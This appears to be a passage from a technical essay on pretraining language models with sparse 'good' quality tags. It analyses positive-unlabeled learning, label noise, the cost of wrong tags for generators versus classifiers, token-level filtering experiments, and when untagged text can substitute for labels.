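In the running example, the left side is 0.3/√6,000 + 1/√1,000,000 = 0.00487. The right side equals this when n₋ is about 20,600. By this measure, the untagged text is as useful as about 20,600 labelled bad documents.

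This is consistent with the earlier finding that the absence of a tag carries only 61 bits of information across the whole corpus, because the useful information here comes from the text of the documents. That text shows very accurately what the corpus as a whole looks like, and subtracting a sample of good text is enough to work out what bad text looks like.

The sample of good text limits how accurate the subtraction can be. The current data are equivalent to 20,600 labelled bad documents. Unlimited untagged text would raise that figure to about 32,700, while quadrupling the number of tags to 24,000, with the same corpus, would raise it to about 57,000. A developer in this position should therefore spend money on tags before collecting more untagged text.

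The comparison assumes that π is known, that the tagged and untagged documents are separate random samples, and that the classifier isn't too flexible. It also compares upper bounds, so the classifier with the lower bound won't necessarily make fewer mistakes. The predictions held up well in Niu and colleagues' experiments on artificial data and nine standard datasets, but these used small models and at most a few hundred examples. Kiryo and colleagues note that for a model flexible enough to fit anything, the bounds become trivial and the advantage disappears. The figure of 20,600 therefore makes most sense for a simple classifier using precomputed features, perhaps from a language model, and doesn't apply to pretraining a large network.

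### Why generation is easier

A classifier needs π or c to turn its scores into decisions, but a conditional language model only has to imitate the tagged documents. Bekker and Davis write the distribution of those documents as

p(x | tag) = (e(x) / c) · p(x | good)

where e(x) is the propensity of document x and c is its average over good documents. If every good document is equally likely to get a tag, e(x) = c and the fraction is 1. The tagged documents then follow exactly the same distribution as good text, so p(x | tag) = p(x | good).

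This is the most favourable theoretical result for sparse tagging. Ordinary next-token training on the tagged documents has the right target, however few there are. The developer doesn't need to estimate π or correct the risk. The 294,000 good documents without tags don't change that target, because a language model learns only that they are the kind of text that appears without a tag, whereas a naive classifier would learn to classify them as bad.

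The class prior matters again if the developer wants to steer away from bad text and not just towards good text. One could construct the missing "bad" contrast for guidance by subtraction:

p(x | bad) = (p(x) − π · p(x | good)) / (1 − π)

A small error in π can make this calculation fail. If the true π is 0.3, text that is certainly good has p(x | good) = p(x) / 0.3, so guessing 0.4 makes the estimate of p(x | not good) negative for that text.

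Even without a contrasting tag, a model has to learn p(x | good) from 6,000 documents, which at 500 tokens each make up 3 million of the corpus's 500 million tokens. That is far too little text to learn English from, let alone medicine or law, so the model must get nearly all its knowledge from the untagged text and use the tagged documents only to learn how good text differs.

The sample also has gaps. A subject that comes up in one of every 10,000 good documents appears in about 30 of the 300,000, and there is a 55% chance that none of those 30 is tagged. The model would then have no tagged example to imitate and would have to apply what it learned from tags on other subjects. It might do so incorrectly, because equal propensity guarantees only that the tagged documents are a fair sample of the good ones.

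### When only harmful text is tagged

Taggers might instead mark 6,000 bad documents and no good ones. This could be more natural, since people often find it easier to identify a harmful page than to certify a good one.

For a classifier, Niu and colleagues' comparison applies with the roles reversed. With π = 0.3, the untagged text would be worth only about 890 labelled good documents. Labels are generally worth more on the rarer class, so the result depends heavily on how common bad text is. If harmful documents made up 1% of the corpus, the untagged text would be worth about 770,000 labelled good documents, because almost all of it would already be good.

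For generation, however, the tag now marks the wrong thing. Under equal propensity p(x | tag) = p(x | harmful), so supplying the tag produces harmful text. Leaving it out gives the default mixture, which is hardly any better than before. To aim at good text, a developer has to subtract:

p(x | good) = (p(x) − β · p(x | harmful)) / (1 − β)

where β is the harmful share of the corpus. Unlike in the case of good tags, the developer can't avoid estimating this share.

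Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Positive-Unlabeled Diffusion Models for Preventing Sensitive Data Generation*, built an image generator on this principle. They trained it on a small set of images labelled as unwanted and a large unlabelled set that contained some unwanted images. A diffusion model learns by predicting the noise in a corrupted image, so its prediction error ℓ is low for the kinds of image it can produce. The researchers treated exp(−ℓ) as the probability that an image is acceptable, which turned training into a classification problem with a bounded reward for rejecting unwanted images. Without that bound, the error on unwanted images could increase without limit and ruin the model. They estimated the loss on acceptable images by subtraction, with Kiryo and colleagues' non-negative correction.

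In a demonstration with handwritten digits, even numbers were acceptable and odd numbers made up 10% of the unlabelled set. An ordinary diffusion model generated some odd numbers, while the samples from the new method were all even. Takahashi and colleagues report that the method also prevented unwanted images on other datasets without reducing quality. They argue that a small labelled set is enough because unwanted images are less varied than acceptable ones. This is plausible for a narrow category such as sexual images of real people, but less so for "bad text", which can be bad in many ways.

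The method changes the training objective, so it changes what the model generates by default, without a tag in the prompt. It would need some adaptation for text. The natural counterpart of exp(−ℓ) for a language model is the probability of the whole document, which is practically zero for a document that takes 1,500 bits to predict. The method would therefore treat every document as certainly unacceptable, and the penalty on harmful ones would vanish. Using the average loss per token might avoid this.

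### Using a classifier to add more tags

A developer could also use positive-unlabeled learning before pretraining to find and tag more good documents among the untagged ones. Some recent work applies the same idea to data about language models. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive–Unlabeled Learning* (2026) examines comparisons between two models' answers when people have judged only a small subset. It treats the verdicts that match a human judgement as positive examples and estimates how likely the remaining verdicts are to match human preference. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses the approach in preference training for models that write radiology reports.

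*In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained to learn from labelled positives and unlabelled examples. It receives both as one input and returns a probability for each unlabelled example, without further training. On 20 test problems with tabular data, it had higher average accuracy than four standard methods. This shows that a transformer can learn to reason from positive labels alone, but this one was trained specifically to do so, and ordinary pretraining on tagged text may not produce the same skill.

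On harder data, these methods still perform much worse than training on fully labelled data. *Noisy-Pair Robust Representation Alignment for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2025) cites a gap of 14.26% on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, and attributes it mainly to the difficulty of learning useful features from unreliable labels. This might be less of a problem for a classifier built on a pretrained language model, since it gets its features from predicting text.

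Even a fairly good classifier would add many wrong tags. The sensible classifier in the table above tags 350,000 documents as good, but 80,000 of them are bad. The developer would have 58 times as many tags as before, but 23% would be wrong, and the model would learn to produce that share of bad text when asked for good text.

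## How many wrong tags can the method bear?

Researchers have studied wrong labels since the 1980s, mostly in classifiers, and have found that a classifier can end up far more accurate than the labels it learned from. This is less reassuring for a developer who swaps 6,000 correct tags for 350,000 tags of which 23% are wrong. The developer wants a model that writes good text after a tag, and generation doesn't average errors away as classification does.

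Wrong labels are usually called label noise. The harm depends partly on how many labels are wrong, but more on whether the errors are random, depend on the class, depend on the particular text, or come from someone trying to make the training fail.

### Errors at random

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, analysed the simplest case, in which every label has the same probability η of being wrong. They imagine a customs official who learns to spot smugglers by searching every traveller for a while. The official occasionally misses contraband, or arrests a traveller whose bag contains contraband that someone else hid there. After a few such mistakes, it may be that no rule fits all the official's records, and a learner that requires a perfect fit will not find one. Angluin and Laird proved that choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest records works, provided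 η is below one half.

To see why, take a rule that is wrong about a fraction d of travellers. It disagrees with the records when the rule is wrong and the record is right, or the other way round, which happens with probability

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

If a fraction η of the labels are wrong at random, the correct rule disagrees with the labels at rate η. A rule with an error rate of ε disagrees more often, by ε(1 − 2η), and detecting that difference takes on the order of 1/(ε(1 − 2η))² records. By this formula, learning with 10% of the labels wrong takes about 1.6 times as much data as learning with perfect labels, and learning with 40% wrong takes 25 times as much. At 50%, the labels carry no information about the correct rule, so more data doesn't help.

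The learner doesn't have to know η in advance, because it can estimate η from the lowest rate of disagreement with the tags that any rule achieves. Finding that rule can be very slow, though. Angluin and Laird proved the search NP-complete even for rules that only list features an example must have, so no known method stays fast as the list grows.

Some learning methods fail even when errors are rare. *Learning in the Presence of Noise*, a textbook chapter, describes one that drops a condition from its rule if any positive example violates it, so one wrong label can remove a condition that belongs there. Methods that rely on frequencies in large samples are safer, because a learner can correct for a known error rate. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and 74% of documents with footnotes are labeled "good". The true share of good documents among those with footnotes is (0.74 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.2),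 or 80%.

### Calling untagged text bad

Under class-conditional noise, the error rate depends only on whether the text is good or bad. Let ρ₊ be the probability that a good document gets the wrong label, and ρ₋ the same probability for a bad one. A developer who labels every untagged document bad creates this kind of noise, as long as every good document was equally likely to get a tag. In the running example, 294,000 of the 300,000 good documents get the wrong label and no bad document does, so ρ₊ = 0.98 and ρ₋ = 0.

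An error rate of 98% looks hopeless. But Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), require only that ρ₊ + ρ₋ < 1. In other words, a good document must be more likely to carry a "good" label than a bad document is, and here the probabilities are 2% and 0%. A learner who knows the two rates can then correct the loss. Writing ℓ(f, +1) and ℓ(f, −1) for classifier f's loss on a document if it is good or bad, the corrected loss is

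- for a document labelled good: [(1 − ρ₋) · ℓ(f, +1) − ρ₊ · ℓ(f, −1)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)
- for a document labelled bad: [(1 − ρ₊) · ℓ(f, −1) − ρ₋ · ℓ(f, +1)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

This equals the loss with correct labels when averaged over the random errors. Methods of this kind reached over 88% accuracy on artificial data with 40% of the labels corrupted.

The correction increases the error due to limited data because of its denominator. In Natarajan and colleagues' bound, the main term for this error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), which for the sparse tags is 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50. This kind of error typically shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so offsetting the increase would take 50², or 2,500, times as many documents.

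Taken literally, the bound would make the whole corpus worth 400 correctly labelled documents, although 6,000 of them already carry a correct tag. It is so loose because it treats every document as if it had the largest possible weight. With the sparse tags, the corrected loss is 50 · ℓ(f, +1) − 49 · ℓ(f, −1) on a tagged document but plain ℓ(f, −1) on an untagged one. So the large weights fall on only 0.6% of the corpus. (Added up, this is the same as the unbiased positive-unlabeled risk.)

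We can calculate the effect of sparse tagging directly for a single classifier, such as the sensible one compared earlier with a memorising one. If π is known, we can estimate its 11% error rate from the sparse tags with a standard error of about 0.24 percentage points. A random sample of about 17,000 correctly labelled documents would give the same precision. Sparse tagging therefore reduces the effective sample size by a factor of about 57 compared with a fully labelled corpus. This is much closer to 50 than to 2,500, roughly as expected when only one good document in 50 keeps its label. The calculation applies only to a classifier chosen in advance.

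Class-conditional noise leaves the ranking of documents intact, so correcting the loss isn't the only option. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper from gamma-ray astronomy, notes that the only difficulty is where to put the cut-off. Natarajan and colleagues move the cut-off by weighting the two kinds of mistake differently. With rates of 0.98 and 0, missing a tagged document should count 99 times as much as accepting an untagged one. If the rates are unknown, the method in *Classification with unknown class-conditional label noise on non-compact feature spaces* (2019) estimates them from the extremes of the classifier's scores. Like estimating π, this relies on some text being unmistakably good.

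The calculation so far assumes that all 6,000 tags are correct. If 600 of them are on bad documents, the rates become 0.982 and 0.0009, and the factor of 50 rises only to 58. Learning becomes impossible when 4,200 of the tags, or 70%, are wrong, because tagged documents are then no better than the rest of the corpus. A classifier can therefore learn even when more than half of the "good" tags are wrong, if the errors depend only on the class.

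### Errors that follow the text

Taggers are more likely to mislabel some texts than others. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) calls this non-uniform noise. Each text x has its own error rate η(x), and class-conditional noise is a special case. With such noise, an average error rate below one half no longer guarantees success.

Angluin and Laird show this with an example in which the correct label for every item is positive. One kind of item makes up 10% of the data and is mislabelled 60% of the time, while the other makes up 90% and is mislabelled 48% of the time. The correct rule, which accepts everything, disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, which is the average error rate. A rule that accepts only the common kind disagrees with 47.2%. A learner that minimises disagreements will choose this wrong rule, and more data will make that choice more certain.

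*Label Noise* (2024) gives bounds for a learner that trains on noisy labels as if they were correct. Suppose taggers are wrong more often than right on 4% of the corpus, perhaps polished articles promoting quack medicine. The learner's extra error is then at most about four percentage points, plus a term that shrinks with more data. No method can guarantee less than about two points, which is what a learner would get by guessing on those articles if it knew which ones they were. In the worst case, then, ignoring the tagging errors is close to the best any method can do.

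A learner can correct for an error rate of 98% on good documents if the rate is the same for all of them, because a single adjustment is enough. If the error rate varies with the text, correcting for it requires knowing where it is high, and somebody has to judge those texts correctly to find out.

Deliberate sabotage is worse still. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, let an adversary supply each training example with probability β. The adversary knows the true rule and everything about the learner, and can choose any example and any label. To guarantee an error rate below ε, the learner needs

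β < ε / (1 + ε)

so 90% accuracy requires fewer than about 9% malicious examples. The proof takes two rules that differ only on rare examples. Above the limit, the adversary can add examples that make the data look the same whichever rule is true, which leaves the learner to guess. Minimising disagreements works if β is below ε/4, given enough data and time, so the limit is of the right order.

Learners that see only positive examples tolerate far less error. For rules that list required features, Kearns and Li put the limit below ε/(n − 1), where n is the number of features. With 101 features and a target error of 10%, the limit is below one malicious example in 1,000, or six of the 6,000 tags. Even random errors have to stay below a rate of ε/(1 + ε), whereas a learner with both positive and negative examples can in many cases tolerate any rate below one half. These worst-case limits don't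 transfer directly to sparse tagging, because Kearns and Li's positive-only learner has no untagged text for comparison, but they are still a good reason to collect some "bad" tags if the "good" ones are unreliable.

### Why a generator repeats the errors

A classifier has to decide only which label is more likely, so it can be right about a text even if many similar texts had the wrong label. A conditional language model reproduces the distribution of tagged text, including the bad text that got a "good" tag by mistake. If τ is the share of "good" tags that are wrong and the errors depend only on the class, then

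p(x | tag) = (1 − τ) · p(x | good) + τ · p(x | bad)

Suppose all 300,000 good documents and 700,000 bad ones in the corpus are tagged, and 10% of each group has the wrong tag. Then 270,000 good documents and 70,000 bad ones have a "good" tag, so 20.6% of the documents tagged "good" are bad (70,000 / 340,000). This is about twice the error rate because the corpus has more bad documents than good ones. Collecting more data under the same conditions only brings the model closer to 20.6%. Since a document tends to be consistently good or bad, a user would see roughly one bad answer in five rather than a slight flaw in every answer.

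The same tagging schemes therefore rank very differently depending on whether the tags are used to train a classifier or a generator. The table uses Natarajan and colleagues' loose bound for the classifier and assumes that the generator is perfectly trained.

| Tags | Data a classifier needs | Bad text after a "good" tag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every document, no errors | 1× | 0% |
| Every document, 10% wrong each way | 1.6× | 20.6% |
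| 6,000 documents, no errors | 2,500× | 0% |
| 6,000 documents, 600 of them bad | 3,400× | 10% |

A real generator won't get its share of bad text near zero from 6,000 tags, because that is too little training. A larger or better model may reduce this problem, but it can't reduce the errors in the tags. Sparse tagging is quite sensitive to false "good" tags. If taggers mark 2% of good documents and mistakenly mark 0.2% of bad ones, they produce 6,000 correct tags and 1,400 wrong ones, so 19% of the text after the tag is bad.

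A classifier can tolerate wrong labels that would mislead a generator. Rolnick and colleagues reported in 2017 that an image classifier still recognised more than 90% of handwritten digits when trained on 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. If the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, about 11 of every 101 labels are correct, and each wrong digit gets about 10. With enough data, a classifier can detect that small lead. A generator trained on the same labels and asked for a seven would draw a seven only about 11% of the time, so the result is less encouraging for tagged text than it looks. The classifier's success also depends on the kind of error, and *Label Noise*, a later theoretical paper, shows that training on wrong labels works only where the correct label remains the most common one.

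A developer can sometimes make the generator benefit from averaging too, either by training a classifier on the noisy tags and using it to retag the corpus before pretraining, or by using guidance. In the fully tagged example, if the tag affects all good documents equally and all bad documents equally, a guidance strength of 2 cuts the bad share from 20.6% to 2.8%. Both methods work only if the tagging errors are random and the text itself shows whether a document is good. If taggers often mark quack medicine as good, a classifier will learn to do the same, and guidance will produce more quack medicine.

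### What exact labels are worth

Perfectly reliable labels can help a learner far more than slightly unreliable ones. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (Jourdan and Flammarion, 2026) considers a learner that receives samples from an unknown distribution, each labeled good or not good, and must recover the distribution itself. This task is closer to training a generator than the tasks in most work on label noise. In the paper's main example, a sample is good if its probability density exceeds a fixed threshold.

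The average of n samples from a bell curve with a known width and an unknown centre locates the centre with an error that shrinks like 1/√n. If the samples are also labelled, and a sample is good exactly when it lies within 1 of the centre, then a good sample at 4.7 means the centre is between 3.7 and 5.7. A good sample at 3.1 means it is between 2.1 and 4.1, so together they place it between 3.7 and 4.1. As samples accumulate, the outermost good ones come within about 1/n of the edges of the good range, and the interval that could contain the centre shrinks at that rate. With 10,000 samples, 1/√n is 0.01 and 1/n is 0.0001.

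The bell-curve argument used only good samples. Jourdan and Flammarion prove that positive labels alone are enough to achieve a rate of nearly 1/n for Gaussian distributions (bell curves) and Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak. If the same held for text, leaving many good documents untagged would reduce n but preserve the nearly 1/n rate.

The method treats each label as a hard constraint, so one wrong label can rule out the truth. If each label has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all 6,000 are right is about 0.25%. When labels become gradually less reliable towards the threshold, as we would expect when people judge borderline cases, the error still shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, and the labels can improve only the constant in front of that rate. Jourdan and Flammarion suggest that a more forgiving method might keep the 1/n rate if all labels are equally likely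 to be wrong, with a probability below one half. They support this with a heuristic argument and leave the proof open.

The other assumptions fit language modelling poorly. The true distribution has to belong to a known family with a fixed number of parameters, and those parameters have to determine which samples are good. The learner also has to know the form of the quality rule. Jourdan and Flammarion can do without the exact threshold, but only by comparing good samples with bad ones, and sparse tags don't identify the bad ones. Their main example equates good with typical, so applied to text it would favour a common falsehood over an unusual truth. The result is a reason to value reliable tags, but it doesn't predict how fast a language model would learn from them.

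### Wrong labels in a filter

Filtering experiments give a better idea of what wrong labels do in actual pretraining. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to stop language models from learning medicine while letting them learn biology and everything else. A classifier marked individual tokens as medical. In one version, training ignored the model's predictions of those tokens, and in another it also replaced the tokens with a placeholder. With the tokens replaced, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was much less effective, and the equivalent fraction was about 1/30.

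Rathi and Radford first labelled tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into features that people can more easily interpret. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of about 600 medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker signs. They then trained a classifier, which needs less compute, to reproduce these labels. Its labels differed from the originals on 11% of tokens, but the originals also contained mistakes, so the classifier's true error rate is unknown.

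To test the effect of further errors, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. When the error rate was low, even a small increase made filtering much less effective, but the damage levelled off at high rates. Unlike the digit classifier, which withstood 100 random labels for each correct one, a filter can't make up for its mistakes with correct decisions, because every medical passage it misses becomes training text. Text wrongly tagged "good" does harm in much the same way.

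A developer with a poor classifier can still choose which mistakes it makes. Lowering the threshold for marking text as medical raises recall (the share of medical text the classifier catches) but lowers precision (the share of marked text that is medical). The filter then removes nearly all the medical text, along with a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that this gave a better trade-off between forgetting medicine and keeping other knowledge, provided the model was large enough to learn the other subjects from the remaining text. Lowering the threshold also made the models somewhat worse at everything.

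For a "good" tag, the developer should make the opposite trade-off, because tagging a bad document teaches the model to write bad text on request, while leaving a good one untagged does little harm. Of the 350,000 documents that a classifier accepts, the developer could tag only the 50,000 it scores highest. Far fewer of those tags would probably be wrong, though the tagged documents would also tend to be the most obvious kinds of good text.

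Rathi and Radford also tested whether a strong classifier can outperform the weaker one that labeled its training data. They trained a classifier on top of a 13-million-parameter model, used it to label more text, and then used those labels to train a second classifier on top of a 224-million-parameter model. The second classifier did better than the first on tokens but consistently worse on whole documents.

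They don't explain the difference, but it may come from the kind of error. The same word occurs in thousands of contexts, and a teacher that mislabels it in some will get it right in others, so a stronger student can pick out the pattern. A weak document classifier probably relies on a few crude cues and misjudges all documents with those cues in the same way, so averaging wouldn't remove its errors.

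In another experiment that fits this explanation, Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of its document or sentence. Many of these labels were wrong, since a medical article is full of ordinary words. Even so, token classifiers trained on them were only slightly worse than those trained on precise labels. The errors largely cancel out because a word like "catheter" occurs mostly in medical documents, while "the" occurs in documents of every kind.

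If so, taggers should mark sentences rather than whole documents where they can, as Korbak and colleagues did with their automatic scorer. This would help with insults or clumsy code, which a reader can point to, but much less with a false account of a private meeting, where every sentence may look true.

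## When can untagged text stand in for missing tags?

In the running example, 6,000 documents have tags and the other 994,000 have none. Positive-unlabeled learning uses the untagged documents as a sample of the corpus as a whole. They could be more useful than that, because insults resemble other insults and careful reference articles resemble one another. If good and bad text form separate groups that a learner can find without labels, a few tags may be enough to identify which group is which. The assumption that such groups exist is called the cluster assumption, and learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones is called semi-supervised learning.

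### Eleven labels

Suppose a corpus contains two kinds of text, and a learner has read enough of it to sort any document into group A or group B. The learner still doesn't know which group is good, and if it guesses wrong, it will misjudge nearly every document. A "good" label on a document from A, or a "bad" label on one from B, counts as a vote that A is the good group. Say each vote is right 90% of the time, because taggers sometimes make mistakes or because some documents are exceptions in their group. With 11 labels, the probability that at least six votes are wrong, and so that the majority is wrong, is about 0.0003.

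| Labels | Chance of naming the groups the wrong way round |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% |
| 11 | 0.03% |
| 21 | 0.00014% |

Every two additional labels cut the chance by about two-thirds. Castelli and Cover proved in 1995 and 1996 that this exponential decline holds generally when untagged text is enough to determine what the two groups look like. Most methods improve far more slowly, with errors that shrink in proportion to 1/n or 1/√n, where n is the number of labels.

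The proof assumes that the mixture is identifiable, meaning only one pair of groups could have produced the corpus. It also assumes that the learner's model of the groups has the right form, which Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo's *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models and Bayesian Networks* calls the critical assumption. Labels only tell the learner which group is which, so if 10% of the documents in a group are exceptions, the learner will keep misjudging them however many labels it gets.

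Sparse tags would work well in this setting, even though all of them are "good" tags. A missing tag is almost no evidence that a single document is bad, but a large group with no tags is strong evidence that the group is bad. If taggers mark 2% of good documents at random, the chance that a group of 500 good documents has no tags is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 24,000. A developer who knew the groups could safely treat an untagged group of that size as bad. For a group of 50 the chance is 36%, so the developer couldn't tell whether an untagged group that small was good or bad.

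A model could learn to group text by kind during pretraining, since it has to distinguish kinds of text to predict them. The tag would then only have to indicate which group is good.

### The wrong groups

The clearest division in a corpus may not be between good and bad documents. Suppose that in the running example it is between 400,000 formal documents, of which 60% are good, and 600,000 informal ones, of which 10% are good. Four out of five tags then fall on formal documents, so a vote among 11 tags picks the formal group as the good one almost 99% of the time. If the developer tags that whole group, 160,000 of the 400,000 tags are wrong, and 60,000 good informal documents get no tag. Collecting more tags makes the developer more confident in choosing the formal group but doesn't correct these errors.

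Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, asked how much unlabelled data can help a learner that assumes nothing about how labels relate to the data. They let the learner know the exact distribution of unlabelled examples, which is more than a real learner would know. In their simplest case, every document has a score, and all documents above an unknown cut-off are good. Labels narrow the cut-off to a gap between the highest-scoring document labelled bad and the lowest-scoring one labelled good. A learner with only labels might put its cut-off at one end of the gap. A learner that also knows the distribution can put it at the point that splits the text in the gap in half, which halves the worst possible error.

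About 6,900 labels are enough for a learner with no unlabelled text to get its error below 0.1% with 99.9% confidence. A learner with perfect knowledge of the unlabelled text still needs at least 3,100, so that knowledge saves at most about 3,800 labels.

Clusters of documents along the line of scores give no information about the right cut-off, unless we assume in advance that cut-offs tend to fall between clusters. We can remove the clusters by stretching the line where documents are crowded and squeezing it where they are sparse, until the documents are evenly spread. After this, every cut-off still separates the same documents and makes the same mistakes.

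Ben-David and colleagues also proved that the saving is at most a constant factor for rules made of several intervals, even when some labels are random. They conjectured the same for every class of rules. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013), in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, dispute the common belief that the saving must be small without such an assumption.

The cluster assumption can mislead a learner even when two clean groups exist. For example, bad text and good text might follow bell curves centred at 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum has a single peak at 1, which is also the best cut-off. A learner that looks for a cut-off where text is sparse will therefore avoid the best one. In another of Ben-David and colleagues' examples, the curves have different widths, and a cut-off at the thinnest point makes about a quarter more mistakes than the best cut-off.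 In an extreme case, it makes twice as many.

### When more text makes a classifier worse

Adding unlabelled data can therefore do harm, and Cozman and colleagues showed in 2003 how this happens. They studied models that describe how each class generates its examples. If a share s of the examples have labels, then with enough data training settles on the parameters θ that maximise

s · E[log p(x, y | θ)] + (1 − s) · E[log p(x | θ)]

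where x is an example and y its class. The first term rewards a good account of examples together with their labels, and the second a good account of the examples alone. If the model has the right form, the same θ is best for both, and unlabelled data simply makes the estimate more precise. If the form is wrong, the two terms favour different values. The learner then has to compromise, and a small s gives the labels very little influence. At a tagged share of 0.6%, the second term gets 99.4% of the weight.

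Unlabelled records improved a classifier trained on census records when few records were labelled, but made it worse when the labelled set was larger. Cozman and colleagues found that unlabelled examples often help text classifiers. They suggest this is because text has so many features that estimates from a few labels are very noisy, so the gain in precision outweighs the bias. They also suggest that a few hundred well-chosen labels can help more than thousands of unlabelled examples.

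A large neural network is far more flexible than these models, so it is less likely to be restricted to the wrong form. But its capacity is limited, and training it to predict text favors learning the distinctions that reduce its loss the most. Differences in language, subject and format will usually reduce loss more than differences in quality.

### Gaps that only a large sample can show

The optimistic and pessimistic results seem to conflict partly because the value of unlabelled data depends on how far apart the groups are. Singh, Nowak and Zhu worked this out in *Unlabeled data* (2008) for groups that occupy separate regions of a space. Unlabelled data helps when the gap between regions is too narrow to detect with n labelled examples but wide enough to detect with m unlabelled ones. If the gap is wider, the labelled examples are enough and unlabelled ones add nothing. If it is narrower,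 neither sample reveals it. Unlabelled data can also help when groups overlap, because the learner can recognise the overlap as a separate region.

In a d-dimensional space with sides of length 1, the typical spacing between n points is about n^(−1/d). The running example gives the following gaps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | Narrowest gap visible with 6,000 documents | Narrowest gap visible with 994,000 documents |
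| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

In two dimensions, the untagged text can reveal gaps between clusters 13 times narrower than the tagged text can. In 100 dimensions, the difference almost disappears, because even a million points are far apart. Untagged text is therefore much more useful if a model has already reduced documents to a few features that matter for quality. Without them, clusters in the raw text would be very hard to find.

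The theory also requires a great deal of untagged text. For predicting a numerical score, Singh and colleagues' guarantees require the number of untagged documents, m, to be much larger than n²ᵈ, where n is the number of labels and d is the number of dimensions. With 6,000 labels in two dimensions, n²ᵈ is over 10¹⁵. For classification, the exponential gain requires untagged text to grow exponentially with the number of labels. Castelli and Cover's result avoids this requirement by assuming that the groups are already known.

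When the gap is too narrow to find, Singh and colleagues' method does about as well as the best guarantee available from labels alone, so a careful learner can try untagged text without losing much. But if the gap has a fixed width, a learner with enough labels will eventually find it without untagged text, and the advantage disappears. In *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* (2019), Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues still described the conditions for an improvement as not fully understood.

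### Which came first, the text or the judgement?

The distance between groups doesn't explain why text should cluster by quality. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) looks for an explanation in how the data were produced. When someone writes a 7, the digit they intend to write is the label, and it causes the image. All images of a 7 share that cause, so a large collection of unlabelled images will contain a recognisable group of them.

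If the text comes first and somebody judges it afterwards, however, the text is the cause and the judgment is the effect. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the process turning a cause into an effect is independent of how the causes are distributed. Under that assumption, a learner that knows which texts are common learns nothing about how people judge them, so semi-supervised learning is pointless. They support this conclusion with a reanalysis of results from three earlier studies.

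Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, applied the idea to language. A reviewer's opinion comes before the review, so unlabelled reviews should help a program that classifies opinions. Linguists annotate the grammar of a sentence after somebody has written it, so unlabelled sentences should help less. In a task such as classifying a writer's intention, the label is a cause of the text if writers state their intention before writing, but an effect if other people guess it from the text. Jin and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in over 100 published results on semi-supervised learning.

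Taggers read finished documents, so by that standard most value tags are on the unfavourable side. Yet reward models learn human judgements of finished text from a few thousand examples, with the help of a network pretrained on unlabelled text. This is probably because the independence assumption fails. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail when two processes have evolved together, as when a questioner who knows the respondent adjusts the question. Writers likewise know a good deal about how readers will judge them. They choose their words to insult, reassure or instruct, so a tagger who calls the result hostile or helpful is partly recovering the writer's purpose.

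This solution doesn't work for honest mistakes. Someone who misremembers a meeting writes about it in the same way as someone who remembers it correctly, so the writer's purpose doesn't distinguish the two accounts.

### Do values form clusters?

Toxicity is a favourable case because much of it shows in the vocabulary, and pages full of insults and threats would be easy to group without labels. The groups would still be based on wording, so an article that quotes insults to condemn them could be grouped with pages that use them. Clumsy code also has visible signs, such as repetition and poorly chosen names.

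Bad medical advice is a harder case. Much of it belongs to a recognisable genre, and a few tags could mark that genre as bad. But the model may group a polished article promoting a useless treatment with respectable articles, and a crudely written page of sound advice with quackery. A tag learned from these groups would track whether a text is written like reliable medicine rather than whether its advice is sound.

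For a plain factual claim, the form of the text may offer nothing. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1937" have the same style and almost the same words. A model might learn from other documents that one date is more common, but that divides claims into usual and unusual ones. A widespread error would be in the wrong group. (Whether models also form an internal distinction between true and false, which a tag could then name, is a separate question.)

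The cluster assumption is therefore most plausible for properties that a program can already detect, where sparse tags are least needed. Sparse tagging would be most valuable for properties that leave partial traces in the text, such as sound advice.

### Letting a classifier tag the rest

A developer can also use self-training instead of relying only on pretraining. The developer trains a classifier on the few available labels, uses it to label everything else, and trains a second classifier on those guesses, called pseudo-labels. The classifier in the earlier example accepted 350,000 documents as good, 80,000 of them wrongly. Self-training is useful only if the second classifier makes fewer mistakes than the first. It seems odd that it could, since it is trained on the first one's guesses.

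*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) explains how this can happen. The second classifier has to match the pseudo-labels and also give the same answer for a document and slightly altered versions of it. The analysis assumes expansion, which roughly means that any small set of documents in a class has many neighbours in the same class outside the set.

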